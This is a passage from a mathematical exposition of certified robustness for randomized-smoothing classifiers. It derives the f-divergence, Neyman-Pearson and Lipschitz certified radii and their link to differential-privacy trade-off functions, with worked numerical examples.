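Smoothing lost less accuracy on clean images, and on CIFAR-10 it also had the highest certified accuracy. However, its guarantee is statistical, while the relaxation gives a deterministic bound. Li and colleagues estimated p_A and p_B from samples with 95 percent confidence intervals and multiplied the resulting accuracy by 0.95 to allow for errors.

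Their certified accuracy was also higher than PixelDP's on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Part of that lead comes from training with a stability term, since the same certificate gave clearly lower accuracy without it. The comparison on fixed probabilities is therefore a better test of the proof itself.

### Replacing the shifted clouds with a divergence bound

The proof so far uses Gaussian noise only to calculate αμ²/2. Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues generalised it to arbitrary noise and to a broad family of divergences in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, which appeared in 2020. An f-divergence is the average of a convex function of the likelihood ratio. The usual letter for that function is f, but f already stands for the base classifier, so the definition below uses ψ:

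D_ψ = E_clean[ψ(r)], where ψ is convex and ψ(1) = 0

Setting ψ(r) = r ln r gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and ψ(r) = ½|r − 1| gives the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. The Rényi divergence isn't itself an f-divergence, but it is an increasing function of the one with ψ(r) = r^α − 1, so a limit on either implies a limit on the other.

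An adversary with budget R can produce one shifted cloud for each v with norm below R. The framework replaces these clouds with the larger set of all distributions whose divergence from the clean cloud is at most τ. For the certificate to be sound, τ must be at least as large as the divergence that any permitted perturbation causes. For Gaussian noise and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, if R = σ, then τ must be at least 0.5.

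The larger set contains many distributions that no perturbation could produce, such as clouds with a different shape. Including them costs some radius, but it makes the worst case much easier to find. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* states the resulting problem with three unknowns, the probabilities q_A, q_B and q_C of the top class, the runner-up and all other classes combined:

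minimise q_A − q_B

subject to q_A + q_B + q_C = 1 and D_i(q‖p) ≤ τ_i for every divergence i in use

Here p is (p_A, p_B, 1 − p_A − p_B), and the three unknowns cannot be negative. The certificate holds if the minimum is at least zero. The program is convex, so standard software solves it quickly regardless of the image's dimension.

Three unknowns are enough because the data-processing inequality is tight on the larger set. The inequality guarantees that every distribution in the set gives class probabilities q that satisfy the constraints. Conversely, for any q that satisfies them, multiplying the density of the clean distribution by q_c/p_c wherever f outputs class c gives a distribution with class probabilities q. Its likelihood ratio to the clean distribution is constant within each class, so its divergence from the clean distribution equals that of q from p, and it belongs to the set.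 For Gaussian noise, this distribution is the clean Gaussian reweighted by region rather than a shifted Gaussian, and all the looseness of the method comes from admitting such distributions.

Li and colleagues' certificate is the case with one Rényi constraint and τ = αμ²/2. The minimum of q_A − q_B is nonnegative as long as τ is at most −ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M), the least divergence that leads to a tie. Adding constraints never reduces the radius. In the running example, combining several Rényi orders gives the same radius as the best single order, because only one tie is possible and some order has to exclude it. Hockey-stick divergences, another family of f-divergences, give a larger radius, and a full set of them recovers the tight certificate.

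The method needs an upper bound on a divergence, but not the shape of the regions where the likelihood ratio is high or low. This matters for complicated noise, where those regions are hard to describe but a bound on the divergence may still be available. CRFL uses the program for noise on a model's parameters instead of its input, and *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) uses it for noise on both.

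### Using more than p_A and p_B

Dvijotham and colleagues consider two settings. In the information-limited setting, the proof uses only p_A and p_B, while in the other it uses the full distribution of the base classifier's outputs under noise. The difference appears in the dual of the optimisation problem, which CRFL derives step by step.

Let m be the margin on a noisy copy, meaning the score of class A minus the score of class B. If f names a single class, m is 1 for class A, −1 for class B and 0 for any other class. The average margin on a perturbed cloud equals E_clean[r · m], so the worst case over all distributions in the set is

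minimise E_clean[r · m] over all r ≥ 0, subject to E_clean[ψ(r)] ≤ τ and E_clean[r] = 1

Lagrange's method gives the first constraint a price λ and the second a price κ, and moves both into the quantity to minimise. After that, nothing links the values of r at different points, and each point has its own small problem. Solving these leaves a maximisation over two numbers:

maximise κ − λτ − E_clean[ψ*(κ − m)] over λ ≥ 0 and κ

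where ψ*(u) is the maximum of ur − λψ(r) over r ≥ 0. The prediction is safe if the result is at least zero. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, ψ*(u) is λ exp(u/λ − 1). Solving for the best κ and writing z for 1/λ turns the condition into

τ ≤ the maximum over z > 0 of −ln E_clean[exp(−z · m)]

If f names a single class, the average on the right is p_A e^(−z) + p_B e^z + 1 − p_A − p_B. It is smallest when e^z = √(p_A/p_B), which gives the closed form in CRFL:

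τ ≤ −ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²)

Expanding the square gives 1 − p_A − p_B + 2√(p_A p_B), so this is Li and colleagues' bound in the limit α → 1. Knowing the full distribution of outputs adds nothing for a classifier that outputs a single class, since p_A and p_B already determine the distribution of m.

The full distribution does help when the base classifier gives graded scores. Suppose there are two classes. On 90 percent of noisy copies the scores are 0.95 for A and 0.05 for B, and on the other 10 percent they are 0.45 and 0.55. The average scores are 0.9 and 0.1, as in the running example. The margin is 0.9 on most copies and −0.1 on the rest, so the condition becomes

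τ ≤ the maximum over z > 0 of −ln(0.9 e^(−0.9z) + 0.1 e^(0.1z))

The best z is ln 81, or about 4.39, and the maximum is about 1.76. Setting μ²/2 equal to this maximum gives a radius of 1.87σ, compared with 1.011σ from the average scores alone. The averages are consistent with the runner-up winning 10 percent of noisy copies outright. In the full distribution, the runner-up never leads by more than 0.1, so an adversary gains much less by moving probability towards the copies where it leads. However, this method needs a reliable bound on the average of exp(−z · m), which is harder to get from samples than a bound on a proportion.

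Dvijotham and colleagues report improvements over earlier methods in either computation time or certified robustness, based on experiments with several image classification tasks, one audio classification task and several kinds of perturbation. Earlier certificates had mostly covered Gaussian or discrete noise and simple norms, so much of the gain is in the wider choice of noise and perturbation. For Gaussian noise and ℓ2 perturbations, with only p_A and p_B available, the framework could not have improved on the radius of Cohen and colleagues, which was already tight.

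## The exact Gaussian certificate from the Neyman-Pearson lemma

The certificates from differential privacy and Rényi divergence rely on bounds that no base classifier reaches. Cohen and colleagues instead found the least robust base classifier. For Gaussian noise it has a simple shape, and its class probabilities give the exact values of lowest(v) and highest(v). Using these values raises the certified radius in the running example from 1.032σ to 1.282σ.

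### The base classifier as a statistical test

The Neyman-Pearson lemma concerns tests that use one random draw to decide which of two known distributions produced it. Here the draw is a noisy copy of either the clean or the perturbed input. A false alarm is an answer of "perturbed" for a noisy clean copy, and a miss is an answer of "clean" for a noisy perturbed copy. A test that always answers "perturbed" never misses, so tests are compared by their miss rates at a given false-alarm rate. According to the lemma, the best test answers "perturbed" wherever the likelihood ratio, perturbed over clean, exceeds a threshold set by the permitted false-alarm rate.

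Every base classifier is also a test of this kind if we treat class A as no alarm and any other class as an alarm. Its false-alarm rate is 1 − p_A, and its miss rate is the probability of class A on the perturbed input. The least robust base classifier makes that probability as low as possible, so it is the best test. Therefore lowest(v) is the lowest miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 1 − p_A, which is the value of the two distributions' trade-off function at 1 − p_A. For the runner-up, we treat class B as an alarm and any other class as no alarm. The false-alarm rate is then at most p_B, and highest(v) is the highest rate at which any such test detects the perturbation.

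### Proof of the lemma

As before, h(z) is the probability that f outputs class A on input z, and r(z) is the likelihood ratio. Let S be the region where r(z) is at most a threshold k, chosen so that a noisy copy of the clean input falls in S with probability p_A. By the lemma, the probability that f outputs class A on a noisy copy of the perturbed input is at least the probability that the copy falls in S.

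1. Let s(z) be 1 inside S and 0 outside. The product (h(z) − s(z)) · (r(z) − k) is never negative, because neither factor is positive inside S and neither is negative outside it.
2. The average of this product over noisy clean copies is therefore not negative either, which gives E_clean[h · r] − E_clean[s · r] ≥ k · (E_clean[h] − E_clean[s]).
3. Weighting by r turns an average over clean copies into an average over perturbed copies. The left side is therefore the probability of class A on the perturbed input minus the probability of S there.
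4. The right side is k times the difference between class A's probability on the clean input and p_A. This is not negative, because class A has a clean probability of at least p_A.

We can also think of the proof as choosing which points to assign to each class. The points assigned to class A must have total clean probability p_A, and each unit of clean probability at z contributes r(z) units of perturbed probability. The least robust classifier therefore assigns class A the points with the lowest ratio first. By the same argument with the inequalities reversed, the runner-up's perturbed probability is largest when it is assigned the points with the highest ratio.

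The proof also covers randomized base classifiers and does not require a particular noise distribution. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* uses the lemma in this general form. Gaussian noise makes the lemma easier to apply because some threshold k always matches p_A exactly and the region S is easy to describe.

### The worst case is a half-space

In the one-dimensional picture, the likelihood ratio at position t is exp(μt − μ²/2). This increases with t, so the ratio is below k exactly when t is below some cut-off. In the full space of images, these points form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary is perpendicular to v because only the position along v affects the ratio.

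For noisy copies of the clean input, t is standard normal, so a half-space with clean probability p_A has its cut-off at Φ⁻¹(p_A). Written out for images, the least robust classifier outputs class A on

S = all z with v · (z − x) ≤ σ‖v‖ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

where the dot is the inner product. For noisy copies of the perturbed input, t is μ plus a standard normal number. It falls below the cut-off when the standard normal number is below Φ⁻¹(p_A) − μ. The runner-up's worst case is the half-space at the far end, with its cut-off at −Φ⁻¹(p_B). The two values are therefore

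lowest(v) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − μ)

highest(v) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + μ)

In the running example with μ = 1, they are Φ(0.28) = 0.61 and Φ(−0.28) = 0.39, the probabilities found earlier for the least robust of the three base classifiers.

### The radius for two classes and for many

With two classes, class A stays in first place as long as its probability exceeds one half. Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − μ) is above one half exactly when μ is below Φ⁻¹(p_A). Since μ is the norm of v divided by σ, the certified radius is

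R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

With more classes, class A can lead with less than half of the probability, so the condition is that lowest(v) exceeds highest(v). Φ is an increasing function, so this is the same as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − μ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + μ. Solving for the norm of v gives

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

If p_B = 1 − p_A, then Φ⁻¹(p_B) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A) and the two formulas agree. The two-class formula remains sound for any number of classes, because the runner-up's probability cannot exceed 1 − p_A. It requires only an estimate of p_A, but it can give a much smaller radius than the other formula when several classes share the remaining probability.

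| p_A | p_B | Radius from p_A and p_B | Radius from p_A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.282σ | 1.282σ |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.547σ | 0.253σ |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.514σ | None |

In the second row, Φ⁻¹(0.6) is 0.253 and Φ⁻¹(0.2) is −0.842, so half their difference is 0.547. If we replace p_B by 0.4, the radius falls to 0.253σ, less than half as much. In the third row, class A leads clearly but has less than half the probability, so we cannot certify any radius from p_A alone.

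The radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1 and p_B approaches 0. Cohen and colleagues point out that this is expected, because Gaussian noise has positive density everywhere, so a base classifier that outputs class A with probability 1 must output it almost everywhere. But the radius grows slowly. With two classes, it is 2.326σ at p_A = 0.99, 3.090σ at 0.999 and 3.719σ at 0.9999.

Cohen and colleagues argue that smoothing remains useful for large images, even though the formula does not include the number of pixels and a perturbation of fixed norm is less noticeable in a larger image. Their reason is that images of higher resolution stay recognisable under stronger noise. For example, averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels shrinks an image from 224 by 224 to 56 by 56 and divides the standard deviation of the noise by four. A classifier that starts with this step can handle σ = 1 on the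 large image as well as σ = 0.25 on the small one, so its certified radius is four times as large on the large image.

### Why no proof can certify more

The formulas for lowest(v) and highest(v) are each exact, but the radius is tight only if one base classifier can reach both values at once. The tightness theorem of Cohen and colleagues states that such a classifier exists if p_A + p_B is at most 1. Then, for every perturbation v with norm above R, some base classifier has the observed probabilities on the clean input but a smoothed prediction other than A at x + v.

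The proof constructs this classifier. It outputs

- class A where t is at most Φ⁻¹(p_A),
- class B where t is at least −Φ⁻¹(p_B),
- the remaining classes in the slab between the two half-spaces.

The cut-offs give classes A and B probabilities p_A and p_B on the clean input. The remaining classes can share the slab in their observed proportions, so that none of them exceeds p_B. On the perturbed input, class A has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − μ) and class B has Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + μ). Once the norm of v exceeds R, class B is more probable than class A, so A is no longer the top class.

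With p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.2, the slab runs from t = 0.253 to t = 0.842. The certified radius corresponds to its midpoint, 0.547. When the perturbed cloud is centred there, classes A and B tie at 0.384 each, and the slab holds the remaining 0.231. If we know only p_A, class B could fill the slab as well. The two half-spaces would then meet at t = 0.253, and the classes would tie when the cloud is centred there.

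The condition p_A + p_B ≤ 1 keeps the half-spaces from overlapping, which is necessary because a classifier cannot output both classes at the same point. The true probabilities of two classes always satisfy this condition, but separately estimated bounds on them may not. If the lower bound on p_A is 0.85 and the upper bound on p_B is 0.20, the formula gives a radius of 0.939σ, which is sound but not tight. Class B cannot have a probability above 0.15, and using 0.15 as its bound gives 1.036σ. Requiring the condition therefore never reduces the certified radius, because whenever it fails, replacing the bound on p_B with 1 − p_A gives a larger radius.

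The theorem applies in every direction, so it determines the shape of the certified region as well as its size. Given only p_A and p_B, the provably harmless perturbations fill an ℓ2 ball, and no proof can certify any perturbation outside the closed ball. The construction uses a different base classifier for each direction v, with boundaries perpendicular to v.

The proof was already tight, so Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, left the certificate unchanged and improved the base classifier. They perturbed training images with an attack on the smoothed classifier, then added noise and trained the base classifier on the results. Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 49 to 56 percent at radius 0.5 and from 19 to 28 percent at radius 2.

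### Linear classifiers reach the bound

When the base classifier is linear with two classes, the certified radius equals the true radius. Such a classifier divides the space along a flat boundary. Let d be the distance from x to this boundary, which is also the norm of the smallest perturbation that changes the base classifier's answer.

Smoothing leaves such a classifier unchanged. More than half of a Gaussian cloud lies on the same side of the boundary as its centre, so g and f agree at every point off the boundary. To find p_A, we need only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary, which has standard deviation σ. A noisy copy stays on the side of x with probability p_A = Φ(d/σ), and the two-class formula then gives

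R = σ Φ⁻¹(Φ(d/σ)) = d

For example, let d = 0.5. At σ = 0.25, p_A is 0.977 and the radius is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. At σ = 1, p_A is 0.691 and the radius is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. More noise gives a linear classifier no additional robustness, and the drop in p_A exactly offsets the increase in σ.

A linear classifier reaches the bound because its region for class A is a half-space. The worst case occurs when the input moves perpendicular to the boundary. A neural network has a curved boundary, and its probability of class A under noise usually falls more slowly in every direction than the half-space's would in the worst case.

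### A second proof from a Lipschitz bound

Two groups proved in 2019 that the radius also follows from a limit on how fast the smoothed probabilities can change. Let p(x) be the probability of one class under noise around x. For any base classifier, Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, which means that it changes by at most 1/σ times the ℓ2 distance between two inputs.

Salman and colleagues prove this by bounding the slope of p. For any direction, let t again be the position of a noisy copy along it, measured from x in units of σ, and let φ be the standard normal density.

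1. Differentiating the Gaussian density shows that the slope of p in this direction is (1/σ) · E[h · t], where the average is over the noisy copies of x. This holds even if h jumps between 0 and 1, because the derivative applies only to the density of the noise.
2. Among all functions h with the same average p, the product h · t has the largest average when h is 1 at the highest values of t and 0 elsewhere. Any other h could gain by moving weight from a lower t to a higher one. The best h is therefore a half-space again, and the largest average is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)).
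3. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is at most 1/σ.

The second step applies the Neyman-Pearson argument to an infinitesimal perturbation. Adding up the slopes along the line from x to x + v shows that Φ⁻¹ of class A's probability falls by at most μ and Φ⁻¹ of class B's rises by at most μ. Class A therefore remains more probable than class B as long as 2μ is less than Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), which gives the same radius as before.

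The transformation Φ⁻¹ is essential for large radii. The slope of p itself is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, which is 0.40/σ at p = 0.5, 0.18/σ at 0.9 and only 0.027/σ at 0.99. A probability near 1 can therefore change only slowly at first, but a single Lipschitz constant for p must cover the steepest case, 0.40/σ. With that constant, the radius would be 1.25σ · (p_A − p_B), which is 1.003σ in the running example and can never exceed 1.25σ. Salman and colleagues make the same comparison with a constant of 0.80/σ, twice as large as necessary for quantities between 0 and 1. They write that the two bounds agree for small gaps between p_A and p_B, but this holds only with the smaller constant and when both probabilities are near one half.

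Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) independently derived the same Lipschitz result by a shorter route in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*. For any function h with values between 0 and 1, they define a random classifier that outputs 1 on input z with probability h(z). When noise is added to the input, the classifier outputs 1 with probability equal to the average of h over the noise. The half-space bounds of Cohen and colleagues cover random classifiers, so they apply directly to this average.

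*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, uses the result to group smoothing with these networks. Their Lipschitz constant comes from their architecture, while a smoothed classifier's comes from averaging over noise. In both cases, the certified radius is a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. For smoothing, the margin is Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) and the constant is 2/σ, because each term can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

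This form of the proof is easy to adapt. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the noise level vary between inputs, as long as it is constant within some ball around x. The Lipschitz bound holds throughout that ball, so the usual radius remains valid up to its edge. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds a Lipschitz limit on the base classifier to the search for the steepest h, which can only reduce the slope and enlarge the radius.

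### Certificates for scores

The Lipschitz proof treats one function with values between 0 and 1 at a time. The function can be the probability of a class or the average of a graded score, and two scores need not belong to mutually exclusive classes. The differential-privacy proof is equally general but gives a looser bound.

Levine and colleagues needed this for saliency maps, which score each pixel's importance to a prediction. If two pixels have smoothed scores of 0.9 and 0.7, the first score stays above the second for every perturbation of norm below (σ/2) · (1.282 − 0.524), or 0.379σ. The bound is not loose even though the scores add up to more than 1, because both pixels can be important on the same noisy copy, so the two half-spaces may overlap. Levine and colleagues use such comparisons to certify how many of the K most important pixels must stay among the top K. Gradient scores gave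 no useful guarantee on ImageNet, so Levine and colleagues set the highest scores on each noisy copy to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging.

*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to a classifier's confidence scores. A vote among noisy copies counts a copy assigned to class A with 51 percent confidence the same as one assigned with 99 percent, so a prediction can have a large certified radius even though the network is unsure on every copy. Using networks trained by Cohen and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues found very little correlation between certified radius and confidence. Many ImageNet images had large radii but low scores.

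Their certificate instead gives a radius within which the average score of class A stays above a chosen level c. Suppose first that we know only its average ē at the clean input, with scores between 0 and 1. By the Lipschitz bound, the average after a shift of μ is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(ē) − μ), so the radius is

R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(ē) − Φ⁻¹(c))

With ē = 0.9, the average score stays above 0.8 up to a distance of 0.440σ and above 0.5 up to 1.282σ. The second distance is the ordinary two-class radius. The first is smaller because it guarantees that the classifier stays confident as well as keeping its answer.

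A stronger certificate uses the distribution of the scores. For any level s, "the score is at least s" is an event, and the half-space bound limits how far its probability can fall. The average score is the area under the curve of these probabilities, the identity that also underlies the PixelDP proof. Kumar and colleagues choose levels s₁ < s₂ < … < s_n and let p_j be the probability of a score of at least s_j on the clean input. With s₀ = 0, the average score after a shift of μ is at least

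Σ (s_j − s_(j−1)) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_j) − μ), summed over j = 1 to n

For this bound, the least robust classifier's score falls in steps along the direction of v instead of dropping from 1 to 0 at a single boundary.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that class A scores 0.55 on every noisy copy. The average score alone gives a two-class radius of only 0.126σ, because a classifier that scores 1 on 55 percent of copies and 0 on the rest has the same average. The full distribution of scores gives an infinite radius, because the score is at least 0.55 with probability 1 and no shift can reduce that probability.

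The earlier example with graded scores lies between these extremes. Class A scores 0.95 on 90 percent of noisy copies and 0.45 on the other 10 percent, for an average of 0.9. After a shift of μ, the average is at least 0.45 + 0.5 · Φ(1.282 − μ). This exceeds 0.5 when Φ(1.282 − μ) is above 0.1, which holds for μ below 2.563. The radius is therefore 2.563σ, twice the 1.282σ obtained from the average alone. The Kullback-Leibler certificate gave 1.87σ for the same distribution of scores.

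In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 100,000 noisy copies per image, Kumar and colleagues certified clearly more images with the distribution than with the average, for example at radius 0.25. On CIFAR-10, the advantage mostly remained even when they made no allowance for sampling error in the average. But the certificate does not make the scores trustworthy. If a network is overconfident on the clean image, the certificate guarantees only that its average score stays high nearby.

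## How the three methods are related and how much radius each loses

In the running example, where p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the differential-privacy proof gives a radius of 0.390σ, the Rényi proof 1.032σ and the Neyman-Pearson proof 1.282σ. All three proofs bound the same curve, the trade-off function of the noisy clean input and the noisy perturbed input. The Neyman-Pearson proof uses the whole curve. The differential-privacy proof, PixelDP, uses one straight line below it, and the Rényi proof uses a divergence that reduces the curve to a single number.

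### The trade-off function

Consider again a test that decides from one noisy copy whether the input was clean or perturbed. The trade-off function T gives the lowest miss rate that any test can reach at each false-alarm rate a. For Gaussian noise and a shift of μ, the half-space calculation from the Neyman-Pearson proof gives

T(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − μ)

With μ = 1, a test that allows 1 percent false alarms misses at least 91 percent of perturbed copies. At 10 percent false alarms it misses at least 61 percent, and at 50 percent at least 16 percent. With μ = 0 the two clouds coincide, and T(a) = 1 − a, the same as random guessing.

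As that proof showed, the exact worst case for class A is the value of T at 1 − p_A:

lowest(v) = T(1 − p_A) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − μ)

For the runner-up, it is highest(v) = 1 − T(p_B). The smoothed prediction is therefore safe if

T(1 − p_A) + T(p_B) > 1

Privacy researchers use the same curve. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) proposed f-differential privacy, where f is a trade-off function, not a classifier. A randomized computation satisfies f-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring inputs, the trade-off function of its two output distributions is nowhere below f. This gives a lower bound on the errors of anyone who tries to tell the neighbours apart from the output. Adding Gaussian noise to an image satisfies the definition with the function T above as f, if neighbours are images at most μσ apart. *One-Shot Private Confidence Regions via Resampling* (Pandey,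 Loh and colleagues, 2026) uses f-differential privacy to publish confidence regions without exposing individual records.

In *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) link differential privacy to smoothing through a lemma they credit to Lyu and colleagues. If the noise satisfies f-differential privacy for all perturbations in a given set, the probability of class A is at least f(1 − p_A) for all of them. They note that the lemma mostly restates the problem, because one must still find f, for example with the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

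### The privacy profile and the hockey-stick divergence

A computation that satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for one pair of values satisfies it for many others, since a larger ε permits a smaller δ. The privacy profile δ(ε) records the smallest valid δ for each ε. For a single perturbation, with P for probabilities on the noisy clean input and Q for those on the noisy perturbed input, it is

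δ(ε) = the maximum over all sets S of P(S) − e^ε · Q(S)

The best S contains every point where the clean density exceeds e^ε times the perturbed density, because each such point adds to the difference and every other point reduces it or leaves it unchanged. The profile is therefore the integral of the positive part of the clean density minus e^ε times the perturbed density, which is called the hockey-stick divergence of order e^ε. It is named after the graph of max(r − β, 0), which is flat up to β and then rises in a straight line. At order 1, where ε = 0, the divergence equals the total variation distance.

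For Gaussian noise we can work out the profile in the one-dimensional picture.

1. At position t, the clean density divided by the perturbed density is exp(μ²/2 − μt).
2. This exceeds e^ε exactly when t is below μ/2 − ε/μ, so S is everything to the left of that point.
3. For noisy clean copies, t is standard normal, so P(S) = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ).
4. For noisy perturbed copies, t has mean μ, so Q(S) = Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

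The exact Gaussian profile is therefore

δ(ε) = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ)

The formula holds for every real ε, including values above 1. For every ε, its value increases with μ, so the longest perturbations within a given radius are the worst.

### Each (ε, δ) pair is a line under the curve

Take the best test with false-alarm rate a, and let S be the set of points where it raises no alarm. Then P(S) = 1 − a and Q(S) = T(a). The privacy inequality for this set is

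1 − a ≤ e^ε · T(a) + δ(ε)

Solving for T(a) gives a lower bound on the trade-off function:

T(a) ≥ e^(−ε) · (1 − a − δ(ε))

For a fixed ε, the right side is a straight line in a with slope −e^(−ε). The line touches the trade-off function because δ(ε) is the smallest valid value. Substituting a = 1 − p_A into the right side gives e^(−ε)(p_A − δ(ε)), which is PixelDP's lower bound on the probability of class A. A single (ε, δ) guarantee is thus one supporting line of the trade-off function, and it gives the exact worst case only where the two touch.

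All the lines together determine the curve because T is convex. To see this, suppose we toss a coin to choose between two tests. The result is another test, and both of its error rates are averages of the originals. The lowest miss rate at an intermediate false-alarm rate is therefore never above the straight line between two points on the curve. At every false-alarm rate, some supporting line touches a curve of this shape, so nothing is lost by describing it through its lines. The conversion in both directions is

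T(a) = the maximum over all real ε of e^(−ε) · (1 − a − δ(ε))

δ(ε) = the maximum over all a of 1 − a − e^ε · T(a)

Saxena and colleagues write the second line with a convex conjugate, which describes a convex curve by its supporting lines. Dong, Roth and Su had proved the equivalence for symmetric neighbours, where x′ is a neighbour of x whenever x is a neighbour of x′. Saxena and colleagues extended it to asymmetric neighbours, such as when a neighbouring dataset can add records but not remove them.

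Putting the conversion into the safety condition gives their robustness test. The prediction cannot change if

max over ε of e^(−ε) · (p_A − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε) · (1 − p_B − δ(ε)) > 1

The first term is the lowest possible probability of class A on the perturbed input, and the second is the lowest possible probability of any class other than B. The two maxima are separate, so ε can differ between them.

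For a set of perturbations, δ(ε) is the largest value that any of them produces. If different perturbations are worst at different values of ε, the curve from the combined profile can lie below all of their trade-off functions. Saxena and colleagues avoid this loss by splitting the perturbations into groups, running the test for each group and keeping the worst result. The split is unnecessary for Gaussian noise with an ℓ2 limit, because perturbations at the edge of the ball are worst at every ε.

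### Recovering the exact Gaussian bound

Maximising over ε should return the Neyman-Pearson bound, and for Gaussian noise we can check this directly. A line touches the curve at the false-alarm rate of the test that defines S. The line we need is therefore the one whose set S has clean probability p_A, which means μ/2 − ε/μ = Φ⁻¹(p_A). Solving for ε gives

ε = μ²/2 − μ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

At this ε, the first term of the profile is p_A and the second is e^ε · Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − μ). Subtracting the profile from p_A leaves only the second term, and multiplying by e^(−ε) removes the factor in front of it:

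e^(−ε) · (p_A − δ(ε)) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − μ)

This is lowest(v), the exact minimum. No valid lower bound can exceed it, so no other ε gives a higher bound. For this ε, e^(−ε) is the likelihood-ratio threshold k from the Neyman-Pearson proof.

At the edge of the running example, μ and Φ⁻¹(p_A) are both 1.282, so the best ε is −μ²/2, or −0.821. The table gives the lower bound on class A's probability at this distance for several values of ε.

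| ε | Exact δ(ε) | Lower bound on class A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.233 | 0.245 |
| 0.5 | 0.350 | 0.334 |
| 0 | 0.478 | 0.422 |
| −0.5 | 0.605 | 0.486 |
| −0.821 | 0.680 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 0.718 | 0.495 |
| −1.5 | 0.808 | 0.411 |

In the row for −0.821, e^(−ε) is 2.273 and 2.273 × (0.9 − 0.680) = 0.500, so class A is at one half, as it should be at the edge of the tight radius.

### Why ε has to be negative

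No nonnegative ε gives a bound above 0.422 at this distance, so someone who tries only the usual values of ε would miss the exact certificate. Privacy engineers have no reason to consider a negative ε. It makes e^ε smaller than 1, so the inequality limits an event's probability on one input to a fraction of its probability on the other, plus a large δ. At ε = −0.821, the fraction is 0.44 and δ is 0.68.

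That is the right kind of inequality for class A. The adversary gains from the 10 percent of noisy copies outside class A, where the likelihood ratio is high. Every copy in class A has a likelihood ratio below the threshold of 2.27. A line with ε ≥ 0 has a slope between −1 and 0, but the curve is steeper at a false-alarm rate of 0.1, with a slope of −2.27.

We can avoid the negative value by applying the privacy inequality to the complement of class A with the inputs swapped. The probability of "not A" on the perturbed input is then at most e^ε(1 − p_A) + δ(ε). At ε = +0.821, the exact δ is 0.273, so this bound is 2.273 × 0.1 + 0.273 = 0.500, and class A has probability at least 0.500. With two classes, "not A" is the runner-up, class B, so using a negative ε for class A is equivalent to using a positive ε of the same size for class B.

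In general, for symmetric neighbours, the two halves of the profile carry the same information:

δ(−ε) = 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ(ε))

In the example, 1 − 0.440 × (1 − 0.273) is 0.680, as in the table. Dong, Roth and Su therefore use only ε ≥ 0 and take the larger of two bounds at each ε, e^(−ε)(1 − δ(ε) − a) and 1 − δ(ε) − e^ε · a. The second bound comes from the complement, and PixelDP's condition for class A includes only the first.

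### Two hockey-stick constraints are enough

The f-divergence framework of Dvijotham and colleagues recovers the tight certificate if it uses hockey-stick divergences of every order. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* restates a stronger theorem, which shows that two well-chosen orders are enough.

Let H(β) be the largest value of Q(S) − β · P(S) over all sets S and all permitted perturbations. The order β plays the role of e^ε, and for Gaussian noise H(β) equals δ(ln β) by symmetry. (As an f-divergence, the hockey-stick divergence subtracts 1 − β from this value when β is below 1, so that it is zero for two equal distributions.) Write q_A and q_B for the probabilities of the two classes on the perturbed input. Applying the definition to "not A" with one order and to B with another gives

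q_A ≥ 1 − β_A · (1 − p_A) − H(β_A)

q_B ≤ β_B · p_B + H(β_B)

The theorem uses the orders that maximize the difference between these two bounds. Each bound then touches the trade-off function where it is needed, so constraints at other orders do not improve the result.

For Gaussian noise, the best orders are the likelihood ratios at the boundaries of the two half-spaces. With p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.2, the tight radius is 0.547σ, and the orders are 0.989 for class A and 1.365 for class B. At this radius, the lower bound on class A's probability and the upper bound on class B's both equal 0.384, so the two classes tie for the least robust classifier. In the running example, the half-spaces share one boundary, so both orders are 2.27 and a single constraint is enough.

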